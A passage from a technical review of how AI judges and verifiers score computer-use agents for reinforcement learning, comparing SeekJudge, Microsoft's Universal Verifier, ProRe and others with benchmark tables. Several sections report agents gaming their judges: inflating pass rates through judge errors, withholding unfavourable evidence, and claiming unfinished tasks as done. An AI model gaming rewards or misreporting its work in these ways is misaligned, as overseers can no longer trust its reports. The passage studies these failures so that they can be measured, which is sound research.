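Under outcome-only GRPO, both steps would get 1.73 in a successful run and −0.58 in a failed one. The step scores therefore keep useful actions in failed runs from being penalized, but the same actions are still rewarded far more if the agent finishes the task.

Shang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on three OSWorld applications, with eight runs per task, and OSWorld's checkers scored the results. These are averages over three test runs:

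| Training | Chrome | Impress | Calc | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 32.1% | 7.6% | 22.6% |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 37.0% | 41.6% | 12.8% | 30.4% |
| With adaptive-group step scores | 43.4% | 43.3% | 17.0% | 34.5% |

Outcomes alone gave 7.8 points, and the step scores added another 4.1, or about six of the roughly 140 tasks. Scores from SeekJudge, another step judge, added 1.0 point in the same setup. The gain was largest in Chrome and smallest in Impress, the presentation program.

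The outcome term can counteract the step scores only when runs of the same task have different outcomes. If all eight runs fail, the outcome term is zero for each of them, and the step scores alone determine the update. The agent then learns to imitate whatever the judge rated above average, and the coefficient of 0.5 only makes the update smaller. All eight runs would fail in at least half of the groups at the untrained agent's 7.6% success rate on Calc, the spreadsheet program.

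## Rubrics and judges that gather evidence: Microsoft's verifier

Step scores can credit an agent for good work in a failed run, but they take many separate judgments, and the judges approve too many wrong steps. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Microsoft, describe the Universal Verifier, a judge that gives this credit once for the whole run. It returns a graded score for how well the agent worked and a separate yes or no for whether the user got what they asked for.

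### Writing the rubric

The judge first writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, using only the task instruction. An early version wrote the rubric and scored the run in one model call, and tended to choose criteria that the run happened to meet.

Other problems came from the criteria themselves. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The run earned 5 of 9 points and failed. The new rubric left out those three criteria, and the run passed with 5 of 6.

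An agent should also lose points only once for each mistake. In another task, the agent had to find the person with the longest last name among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. The process score is

process score = points earned / points available

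counting only the criteria that apply. An agent that had to find the price of a window seat on an AirAsia flight earned 10 of 13 points. If the flight hadn't existed, the four-point criterion for the price would have dropped out of both totals, and the agent would have scored 9 of 9. Despite its name, this is one score for the whole run, not a score for each step.

### Choosing screenshots for each criterion

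A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. For each criterion, the judge keeps the highest-rated screenshots (five in the paper's example) and chooses later ones when ratings tie. WebJudge also selects screenshots, but it picks one set for the whole task, and that set may leave out the evidence for a criterion met early in a long run.

The judge scores the agent's run against the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and actions and then with the screenshots. If the screenshots conflict with the text and actions, the screenshots take precedence. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. A separate pass checks for side effects too unpredictable to list in a rubric, such as adding a car part to the cart when the user only wanted to compare shipping times.

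The verifier needed 65 model calls to judge a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria. At that rate, the 43,200 verdicts used in OpenWebRL's training would take about 2.8 million calls, though its agent's runs are shorter.

### When a website blocks a booking

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for two on Friday and gives it permission to complete the booking. A rubric for this task might give 2 points for finding the restaurant, 3 for the right date and party size, and 5 for completing the booking.

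| What happens | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books the table | 10/10 | Success |
| The site demands a login the agent doesn't have, and the agent reports this | 10/10 | Failure |
| The agent books the same table through another service | 10/10 | Success |
| The agent books Saturday by mistake | 7/10 | Failure |
| The agent claims a booking that no screenshot shows | 5/10 | Failure |

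The agent loses no process points for the login wall because it couldn't have done anything about it. The same rule covers CAPTCHAs, closed businesses, sold-out dates and searches with no matching results. The outcome is still a failure because the user has no table. Giving up after one failed attempt, ignoring an available filter or making up a result counts as the agent's mistake and lowers the process score.

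Process scores could matter a lot for training on live sites, since access problems caused about half of the failed OpenWebRL runs that its researchers inspected. Suppose five runs all take correct actions, but a CAPTCHA stops three of them. With outcome rewards, GRPO gives the three blocked runs an advantage of −0.82 and makes their correct actions less likely. Process scores give all five runs the same reward, so GRPO doesn't make their actions more or less likely.

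An agent trained on the process score alone would have no reason to look for another route after reaching a login wall, because reporting the wall would score as well as booking the table. Rosset and colleagues don't train an agent on either score.

The two scores often differ. An agent based on GPT-5 had a process score of at least 0.8 on 63.5% of WebTailBench tasks, but the judge counted only 39.9% as successful outcomes. Blocked sites don't explain all of that gap. An agent that adds an unrequested item to the cart, for example, fails on outcome but loses only some of the process points.

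### Agreement with people

To test the judge, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench from runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. Microsoft's own annotators labeled 140 runs on WebTailBench, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labeled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. Both sets have separate labels for process and outcome. The table compares the Universal Verifier with WebJudge and with the WebVoyager benchmark's own judge. The WebVoyager judge receives the screenshots and the final answer but no list of actions. All figures are for outcomes, and kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

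| Judge | False-positive rate, Microsoft / Browserbase | Recall, Microsoft / Browserbase | Kappa, Microsoft / Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 76% / 88% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 67% / 88% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 68% / 69% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

On Microsoft's runs, the Universal Verifier accepts as many successful runs as WebJudge and far fewer failed ones. The published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 Browserbase runs succeeded. The Universal Verifier accepted roughly 12 of these and 7 failed runs, so more than a third of its rewards would have gone to failed runs. WebJudge accepted about 15 successful runs and 36 failed ones.

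Both sets of labels favor the new judge somewhat. Its developers also used Microsoft's 140 runs to improve it. The Browserbase annotators first labeled each run without seeing the judge's verdict, then read the verdict and its reasons and could change their labels. The outcome figures in the table use the final labels.

Annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 33 of them toward the judge's verdict, nearly all from success to failure. Some were clearly corrections. One annotator had accepted a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set the right filters, then learned from the judge that a cheaper car was on the list. Other annotators may simply have deferred to a detailed explanation. Showing annotators some wrong verdicts with equally detailed reasons would help distinguish correction from deference, but the paper reports no such test.

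Against the labels from the first reading, the judge's kappa is only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two people, and it accepts just 38% of successes. The paper's claim that the judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is therefore true for outcomes only after the people have read the judge's reasons. It is true for process scores without that help, at 0.43 for the judge and 0.36 to 0.45 between people. The judge's false-positive rate is still low on the first labels, at 5%, so the main uncertainty is how many successes it misses.

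Definitions of success differ too. A Microsoft expert reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labeled successful and considered eight of them failures. Microsoft's rules can be more lenient on purchases. An agent without explicit permission to pay should stop just before payment, and the judge counts stopping there as success. AgentRewardBench's experts labeled a run a failure when the agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped.

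These differences can change an agent's reported performance considerably. On WebVoyager, the benchmark's own judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9%. If the Universal Verifier's error rates on the labeled runs also applied there, Fara-7B would actually have succeeded on about half the tasks.

### How much comes from the design

GPT-5.2 is a newer model than the ones the two older judges used, so Rosset and colleagues also ran those judges with GPT-5.2. They separately ran their own judge with older models. These are the results on Microsoft's 140 runs:

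| Model | Judge | Kappa | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager's judge | 0.31 | 45% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 0.53 | 36% | 88% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 0.44 | 22% | 67% |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 0.59 | 15% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager's judge | 0.43 | 10% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 0.33 | 7% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 1% | 68% |

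The design of Microsoft's verifier improves agreement regardless of which model runs the judge. The verifier reaches a kappa of 0.64, compared with 0.31 for the original WebVoyager judge, and about two-thirds of that gap remains when both use GPT-5.2. WebJudge's kappa fell with the newer model, so its entire gap with the verifier comes from the difference in design.

Most of the drop to a near-zero false-positive rate comes from the model, although the paper also attributes it to the design. Switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 cut its false-positive rate from 45% to 10%, while the new design with GPT-4o still accepted 36% of failures. With GPT-5.2, the older judges become stricter but also reject many successes, and the new design correctly accepts a good share of those.

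Some of the verifier's advantage may also come from its prompts, which contain the same definitions of process and outcome that Microsoft's annotators followed. The older judges use their own prompts. Giving WebJudge those definitions would be a simple way to test how much they matter.

### An AI agent's attempt to build the judge

The Universal Verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. Its human designer reached a kappa of about 0.7 after 32 experiments over three weeks. To test whether an AI agent could do the same, Rosset and colleagues deleted the prompts and had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, write new ones. After each change, the system measured agreement on the 140 runs and undid any change that raised the false-positive rate. A second agent checked that the prompts didn't contain memorized test examples.

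The agent worked for about a day and leveled off at a kappa of about 0.55. The paper describes this as 70% of the expert's quality, though 0.55 is nearer 80% of the expert's 0.7. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds or reworded rules to fix individual errors, while the expert had drawn general lessons, such as separating minor faults from critical ones. The agent also kept the code and received the design principles, so the test covers writing the prompts for a known design, which should be easier than inventing one.

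When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it exceeded the expert's best score. Its most useful change was to pass the rubric score to the final outcome check and require the judge to find a specific critical problem before rejecting a run that had earned at least 95% of the points. But kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 even when the prompts stayed the same, and all the tuning used the same 140 runs, so a small improvement could easily be luck.

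### Sending an agent to look

Screenshots from a run can't show a page that the agent never opened, however well they are chosen. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by sending a second agent into the live app after the run. If the task was to take two photos, the camera screen may not show whether they were saved, but the second agent can check the gallery.

A general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a short checking task, such as finding the most recent photos. V-Droid, an 8-billion-parameter phone agent, then carries it out. The system summarizes both the original run and the check as short claims, and Gemini decides whether the check's claims confirm or contradict the run's.

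In one run, the agent moved the note "shy_king_copy.md" to another folder and then went back to the original folder. A judge that read the record rejected the run because a file with a similar name was still in the original folder. The checking agent opened the destination folder and found the note. This took 5 steps, compared with 11 for the original task. Checking is usually easier than doing the task because it only requires finding the right page. On AndroidWorld, V-Droid completed 66.7% of checking tasks and 53.6% of the original ones.

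Over more than 3,000 runs from three phone benchmarks, ProRe agreed with the benchmarks' labels 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best of four judges that only read the record. Its average F1 was 83.0%, which was 19.4 points higher than the best of the four. Most of the F1 gap comes from one agent that rarely succeeded. Judging from the reported figures, ProRe correctly accepted four of that agent's runs, and the best of the other judges accepted only one.

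Removing parts of the system gives a better idea of what checking adds. Without the inspection, 7.7% of all runs were false successes and 3.4% were rejected successes. When the inspector received only a generic instruction to check the key states, false successes fell to 2.6% but rejected successes rose to 7.9%, perhaps because the judge treated missing evidence as a sign of failure. With specific checking tasks and the comparison of claims, both error rates were 3.4%.

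In a small test on computers, ProRe judged 92 of 100 OSWorld runs correctly, four more than the next-best judge. Dai and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, but they used the verdicts to decide when an agent should try again. With these retries, V-Droid's success rate rose from 56.5% to 67.2%, about four points more than with other judges.

### The same judge with and without access

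In AJ-Bench, Shi and colleagues tested the value of access to the environment more directly by giving the same models either the record of a run alone or the record plus inspection tools. The benchmark has 516 runs on 155 tasks in web search, files and databases, and office programs. For all but the web search tasks, they rebuilt the final state by replaying the recorded actions.

| Judge | Record only, F1 | With access, F1 |
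|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | not tested |

Both models gained about 13 points, roughly as much as switching to a better model would have added. Gemini 3 Pro with only the record still beat GPT-5-mini with access.

In office programs, access cut GPT-5-mini's false-positive rate on spreadsheets from 37% to 9%, probably because the model could open the file and inspect the cells. On presentations, access raised recall from 33% to 71%, but the false-positive rate stayed at about 15%. These results come from only 19 failed spreadsheet runs and 21 failed presentation runs.

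Even with access, DeepSeek was lenient on other tasks, accepting about half of the failed file-system runs and 57% of the failed database runs. In more than half of its errors on file tasks, it misread what the tools returned, and in over a third it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One task was to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but the agent left one copy of each outside. A judge found every pair and considered the stricter reading of the instruction, but accepted the run anyway.

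More time in the environment helped, especially with documents and presentations. More reasoning didn't reliably help: GPT-5-mini scored 76.0% at medium effort and 73.8% at high effort. Access to tools can even make a judge worse, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose F1 on file tasks fell from 69.8% to 62.7%.

### What live checking costs

An inspection takes time on the machine where the run took place. V-Droid's checks took six to seven steps, compared with 12 to 15 for the tasks themselves, so checking would occupy each phone emulator for about 50% longer. This would add to the delays from slow screen updates and responses, which Hu and colleagues already identify as a bottleneck in training.

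ProRe also costs more, at 6.3 cents per verdict compared with 1.0 to 1.7 cents for the other judges, according to Dai and colleagues. The 6.3 cents covers only writing the checking task and comparing the claims, so it apparently excludes running the second agent. They estimate that if an agent run costs more than 78 cents, ProRe is cheaper overall than the best of the other judges because it misses fewer good runs.

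A more serious risk is that the inspector changes what it is supposed to check. If an agent writes a note but forgets to save it, and the inspector taps "Save" while looking around, the failed run looks successful. ProRe's prompts instruct the judge to ignore any saves or edits the inspector made, but the judge has to notice them first, and ignoring them doesn't undo them. On a real shopping site, a careless inspection could place the order. Read-only access would be safer where the software offers it.

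An inspector is also no use for an old recording if the environment is gone and replaying the actions can't recreate it. Live checking could therefore supply rewards during online training, but it can't label most existing collections of recorded runs.

### Agents that collect their own proof

*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trains the agent to collect evidence of its success before it leaves the environment. For instance, after installing a browser extension, the agent can look for the extension's icon in the toolbar, since the closing dialog doesn't prove much. It then submits the numbers of the steps that prove its success. The system retrieves those actions and the screens that followed, and gives the judge only these, the instruction and the agent's final message.

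The judge, DeepSeek-R1, reads a compressed text description of each phone screen. It has to assume that anything missing from the evidence didn't happen. It examines the evidence three times, and at least two verdicts must be positive. The main rewards are

R = 0.2 for relevant evidence + 0.8 if the evidence proves success

with a penalty of −1 for a malformed answer. Evidence that clearly proves failure also earns the 0.2, so an agent gains something by reporting a failure honestly. A further penalty discourages long submissions, and the agents ended up submitting about 1.5 pieces of evidence on average.

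The agent can't invent a screen, since the system retrieves the evidence from the record, but it can choose which screens to leave out. If it turns on a setting and later turns it off by accident, the earlier screen still looks like proof. It also has no incentive to submit screens that show unwanted purchases or deletions. A judge that also read the list of later actions could detect some of these omissions with little extra computation.

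Cai and colleagues trained agents on 726 phone tasks and tested them on the 138 tasks in AndroidLab. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the agents to imitate runs in which two larger models had also submitted evidence.

| Agent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
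| Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

Most of the paper's headline gain of 26 points, for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, came from the imitation stage. Reinforcement learning added between 0.3 and 9.4 points. Another language model, GLM4, scored the test runs from their full records, so the results don't come from programmatic checks. Cai and colleagues didn't train an agent from the same starting point with a judge that reads the whole run, so it isn't clear whether collecting evidence made the reward better.

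## Judge rewards against programmatic rewards: SeekJudge

The experiments so far provide little evidence about how a judge's reward compares with a programmatic one in the same training setup. In a more direct test from July 2026, some agents trained on the verdicts of OSWorld's checkers and others on scores from a judge called SeekJudge, with the rest of the training kept the same. The judge-trained agents did slightly better on tasks they hadn't practiced. This is surprising because OSWorld's checkers also scored the test, so the other agents had trained on the same measure used to evaluate them.

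### Finding the right screen before reading it

A run may have 50 screenshots, only one of which shows whether the task succeeded. A judge has to find that screenshot and read the right detail in it. Most judges do both at once by reading many images together.

One of these is CUAJudge, which Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) adapted from WebJudge for desktop software in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*. CUAJudge also compares the first and last screens, and must cite evidence for each requirement it marks as met.

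SeekJudge tests CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B on 123 runs where a single screenshot is enough to tell whether the agent succeeded. The input always included that screenshot. Adding other screenshots from the same run lowered F1 from 68% to 61%. Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the judge became more lenient. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not cause a similar drop in F1, which suggests that the problem is competing detail rather than the length of the input.

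SeekJudge therefore divides the work among four roles. Condense and Ground prepare a compact account of the run, apparently by summarizing the screens and linking each action to what it affected. Seek uses this account to generate questions about particular moments, and Analyze answers them by examining the images. Seek can request more evidence for up to eight rounds before it must reach a conclusion.

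The developers tested the roles with two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro as Seek and Gemini 3 Flash as Analyze. The question-and-answer loop helped mainly with finding wrong steps. Removing it lowered F1 for that task from 45.7% to 38.7%, while F1 for whole runs fell from 74.9% to 72.6%. Removing Ground as well made little further difference.

The division also keeps each request short. For a run with 52 screenshots, SeekJudge's longest request is about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for OS-Themis and 80,000 for CUAJudge.

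### Seven scores and nine kinds of step

SeekJudge rates the whole run from 0 to 100 on seven scales: whether the goal is impossible, how ambiguous it is, how suitably the agent explored, how many steps it wasted, how reliable the evidence of success is, how reliable the evidence of failure is, and how much of the task is complete. A small ensemble of decision trees converts these ratings into an estimated probability of success. The version for reinforcement learning omits the first two ratings because they depend only on the task, and GRPO compares runs of the same task.

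The judge also puts every step into one of nine classes, each with a fixed score:

| Class | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | completes a subgoal | +0.15 |
| Correct decision | picks the right option when the text alone doesn't settle it | +0.10 |
| Error correction | reverses an earlier mistake | +0.05 |
| Neutral | other useful steps | 0 |
| Off path | a detour or part of a wrong strategy | −0.05 |
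| Missed correction | ignores a visible sign of trouble | −0.05 |
| Meaningless | repeats an action with a known result | −0.05 |
| Wrong action | causes an error in a later step or the final result | −0.15 |
| False claim | reports an unfinished task as done | −0.15 |

The reward for the run is

R = S + 2 · (average step score)

where S is the estimated probability of success. Every step in the run then gets the same advantage, so the step scores affect how the whole run ranks, not which of its actions get the credit. Using the average instead of the sum prevents an agent from earning more just by taking more steps.

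Suppose eight attempts at a task all fail and S is 0.20 for each. Seven have an average step score of zero, while the eighth reaches two subgoals in ten otherwise neutral steps. Its average is 0.03, so its reward is 0.26. As with BlueLM-GUI's partial credit, GRPO turns that small difference into an advantage of about 2.65. With a programmatic reward of 1 or 0, the agent would learn nothing from these attempts. But with the step term, GRPO also reinforces the best failed attempt as strongly as it would a lone success.

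### Training the judge and running it alongside the agent

A 9-billion-parameter model, SeekJudge-9B, fills all four roles. Its training began with about 20 runs that people had labeled. Claude Code repeatedly revised the scoring prompts so that the scores would match those labels, and larger models then used the prompts to judge about 11,000 runs from phones, desktops and websites. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on the resulting 45,416 examples took 41 hours on eight graphics processors. None of the training tasks appear in the reinforcement learning experiment. As with OS-Shepherd, the small model will probably learn any mistake the larger models make consistently.

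On AgentRewardBench, SeekJudge-9B has 74.2% precision and 79.2% recall. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model in the same four roles has 46.3% precision, so dividing the work among roles isn't enough without the training. The benchmark's own checkers are more precise but miss far more of the successful runs.

The developers also built CUAStepBench, the collection Shang and colleagues later used, in which every step has a human label. It contains 278 runs in 177 applications, chosen from cases where the larger models were uncertain. SeekJudge-9B reaches an F1 of 74.2% for whole runs. An expert who read the same records without seeing the labels reached 82.2%, so some of these runs are hard for people too. The judge finds only about a third of the mistakes in individual steps.

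A slow judge also holds up training, because the update can't begin until every reward has arrived. SeekJudge reduces the wait by starting to judge while the agent is still working. Earlier screens won't change, so only the last part of the judging has to wait for the end of the run. In tests with Qwen3-VL-8B, this cut the time taken by everything other than the agent's and environment's own work from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction, which made the whole round about 17% shorter.

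### The same training with different rewards

The developers trained a separate agent for each combination of two base agents (UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) and three OSWorld domains (Chrome, Impress and operating-system tasks). Chrome has 23 practice tasks and 23 test tasks, Impress has 24 and 23, and the operating-system domain has 12 of each. Training lasted 75 updates, each using eight attempts at eight tasks.

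Every 15 updates, the agents attempted the test tasks three times, and OSWorld's checkers scored the attempts. The reported figure is the average over all five evaluations, not the final score.

| Base agent | Programmatic reward | SeekJudge reward |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22.91% | 27.99% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.15% | 31.63% |

The mean gain is 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.15, though in one domain the programmatic reward produced the better agent. The largest gain was for UI-TARS on Impress, which scored 38.8% under SeekJudge and 30.4% under the checkers. The other five combinations of model and domain gained about 2.3 points on average.

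The 3.3-point gain is almost three standard errors, which looks fairly solid, but it amounts to less than one task per domain. Each combination also had only one training run per reward, and a second run might have given a different result.

A variant of SeekJudge adds each step's own score to that step's reward, so that good and bad actions in a run get different advantages. On the operating-system tasks, this lowered UI-TARS's success rate by 10.0 points and raised Qwen3-VL's by 10.3. With only 12 test tasks, either change amounts to little more than one task, which gives some idea of how unstable the scores are. Over all three domains, the variant lowered UI-TARS's average by 3.4 points and left Qwen3-VL's almost unchanged, so separate credit for each step brought no consistent benefit.

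Averaging over all of training also favors a reward that improves agents quickly. The agents trained on programmatic rewards were still improving at the last evaluation, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. But SeekJudge was ahead at all five evaluations in the average across the six combinations.

Absolute success rates were also low. After training with SeekJudge, UI-TARS solved 16.2% of the Chrome test tasks, whereas the same model solved 28.2% of Chrome tasks without any training in Shang and colleagues' tests. The task sets and step limits differ, so this gap doesn't show that training did harm. But the comparison covers agents that fail most of the time, and partial credit should help most in that setting.

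### Better verdicts or finer scores

The developers tested several versions of the reward on UI-TARS in Impress. OSWorld's checkers measured both success rates in the table.

| Reward | Practice tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic, yes or no | 43.0% | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, yes or no | 21.1% | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score with steps | 30.1% | 38.8% |

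Finer scores don't seem to be the main reason for the gain. SeekJudge's yes-or-no verdicts account for 5.5 of the 8.4 points, and replacing them with a continuous score lowered test success. Adding the step scores then raised it by 5.2 points. But the three SeekJudge versions differ by only half a task to one and a half tasks, so their order could easily change in another experiment.

It's harder to explain how a yes-or-no judge could beat the checkers, because the programmatic reward is perfect if accuracy means agreement with the test. The judge might still teach more useful behavior by accepting correct work that a checker rejects on a technicality. An agentic judge based on Codex disagreed with the checkers' labels on 71 runs in OmniGUIRewardBench, and a person who didn't know the source of each verdict sided with the judge on 48 of them. That shows the checkers make mistakes, but it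 doesn't show that SeekJudge-9B corrected them during this training.

Overfitting is another possible explanation. Over 75 updates, each of the 24 practice tasks was attempted about 200 times. The programmatic agent did far better on those tasks than any of the SeekJudge agents and worse on the new ones, as one would expect if it had learned solutions too specific to the practice set. The two columns of the table can't be compared directly, because practice runs had more randomness and a limit of 15 steps, while test runs had up to 25, but the reversal between the rewards remains.

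Xue and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained UI-TARS on Impress with CUAJudge as the reward. On a fixed set of 256 tasks, test success fell from 34.2% after 75 updates to 32.6% after 225. With new tasks every 75 updates, it rose to 40.7%. An imperfect judge may therefore have an advantage on a tiny training set because the agent can't fit its verdicts as closely, but this advantage might disappear with several hundred tasks.

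SeekJudge's reward also relied partly on programmatic checks. The developers used about 1,000 runs by the untrained agents, labeled by OSWorld's checkers, to fit the model that combines the ratings. With a version fitted only to other benchmarks, UI-TARS reached 36.5% on Impress instead of 38.8%. That is still 6.1 points ahead of the programmatic reward, so the checker-labeled runs explain only a small part of the gain there. Anyone using the judge where no checker exists would have to rely on this second version.

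### Comparing both verdicts during training

Because OSWorld has checkers, the developers could record two verdicts on every practice run, one from the training reward and one from the checkers. If the pass rate under the training reward rises faster than the pass rate under the checkers, the agent may be learning to satisfy the judge without doing the tasks. The table shows how much both pass rates changed over training for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percentage points averaged over the three domains.

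| Source of the reward | Rise in the reward's pass rate | Rise in the checkers' pass rate | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

About 30% of the improvement in SeekJudge's pass rate didn't appear in the checkers' pass rate. SeekJudge was also more lenient than the checkers from the start, with a pass rate 8.2 points higher, and the gap grew to 12.4 points. The checkers may have wrongly rejected some of the runs that SeekJudge passed. Like DigiRL's average error, these figures are differences between totals, so opposite mistakes cancel out.

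CUAJudge did much worse. At the start of training it accepted fewer runs than the checkers, but by the end its acceptance rate was 17.7 points higher than theirs, so most of the agent's apparent progress probably came from exploiting the judge's errors. A test before training would have shown that the judge was strict and given no sign of its later leniency.

Xue and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about the same judge, CUAJudge. People reviewed 288 of their training runs and found that the judge's precision was 98.0% in the first round of training, 89.1% in the second and 95.8% in the third. Xue and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents found no shortcuts to exploit. The agents' scores from the OSWorld, OfficeWorld and ScienceBoard checkers also rose by 3 to 29 points on the applications they practiced.

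Both results may be right. Xue and colleagues generated new tasks in every round, whereas SeekJudge repeated the same 12 to 24 tasks per domain. An agent that attempts a task hundreds of times has many more chances to find a failure that the judge accepts as a success. The two projects may also have run CUAJudge with different models, and one compared its verdicts with those of people while the other compared them with those of programmatic checkers.

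OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise of the three judges, but it wasn't the best reward. It stayed much stricter than the checkers throughout, and the agents' real improvement on the practice tasks was about half as large as with SeekJudge. Averaged over all six combinations, test success with OS-Themis and with CUAJudge was lower at the end of training than at the first evaluation. A judge that is hard to exploit can still be a poor reward if it rejects too many runs the agent could learn from.

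Both of these judges gave yes-or-no rewards, while SeekJudge used its continuous score with the step term. Its lead over them could therefore come from the different judge, the finer reward, or both. The developers compared the two kinds of reward only for SeekJudge, and only on Impress.

### Tests by other groups

No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison. In the closest test, Shang and colleagues added SeekJudge's step scores to the programmatic reward, for an overall gain of only one point. On Impress, where the judge's advantage had looked large, success was 41.1% with the step scores and 41.6% without them.

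In that experiment, by contrast, the programmatic reward raised UI-TARS's success on Impress by 9.5 points without any step scores. Shang and colleagues don't describe any held-out tasks, so their agents may have practiced the tasks they were tested on. If so, the two experiments fit the idea that agents trained with programmatic rewards learn the practiced tasks well, but that what they learn from a small set of tasks carries over poorly to others.

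Other teams can submit judges to SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* if they publish every model call behind their results. In September 2026, all of its entries still relied on logs from the developers' own paper. Even with outside entries, the leaderboard would measure only the judges' accuracy on recorded runs, not the performance of agents trained with them.

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later project, trained a judge that can also inspect the live desktop. The judge lists the conditions for success and decides whether the screenshots show if they were met. If they don't, a second model looks for the missing evidence, for at most two rounds. The judge was trained on the verdicts of OSWorld's checkers. It received a larger reward for a correct verdict reached without an inspection, and a larger penalty for a wrong verdict if it hadn't requested one. Training raised the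 judge's agreement with the checkers from 73.7% to 82.0%.

Wang and colleagues then used the judge to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL agent. They counted a task as solved if at least one of four attempts passed OSWorld's checkers. The agent went from solving 123 of 280 tasks to solving 132, while an agent trained with ZeroGUI's judge solved only four more than before. On the 74 tasks not used for practice, all involving several applications, the number solved rose from 13 to 17. The judge's verdicts matched the checkers' on 81.4% of runs during training, so the agent improved even though nearly a fifth of its rewards were wrong by the checkers' standard. Wang and colleagues report no agent trained on the checkers' verdicts, so their results can't show whether the judge's rewards were better or worse than programmatic ones.
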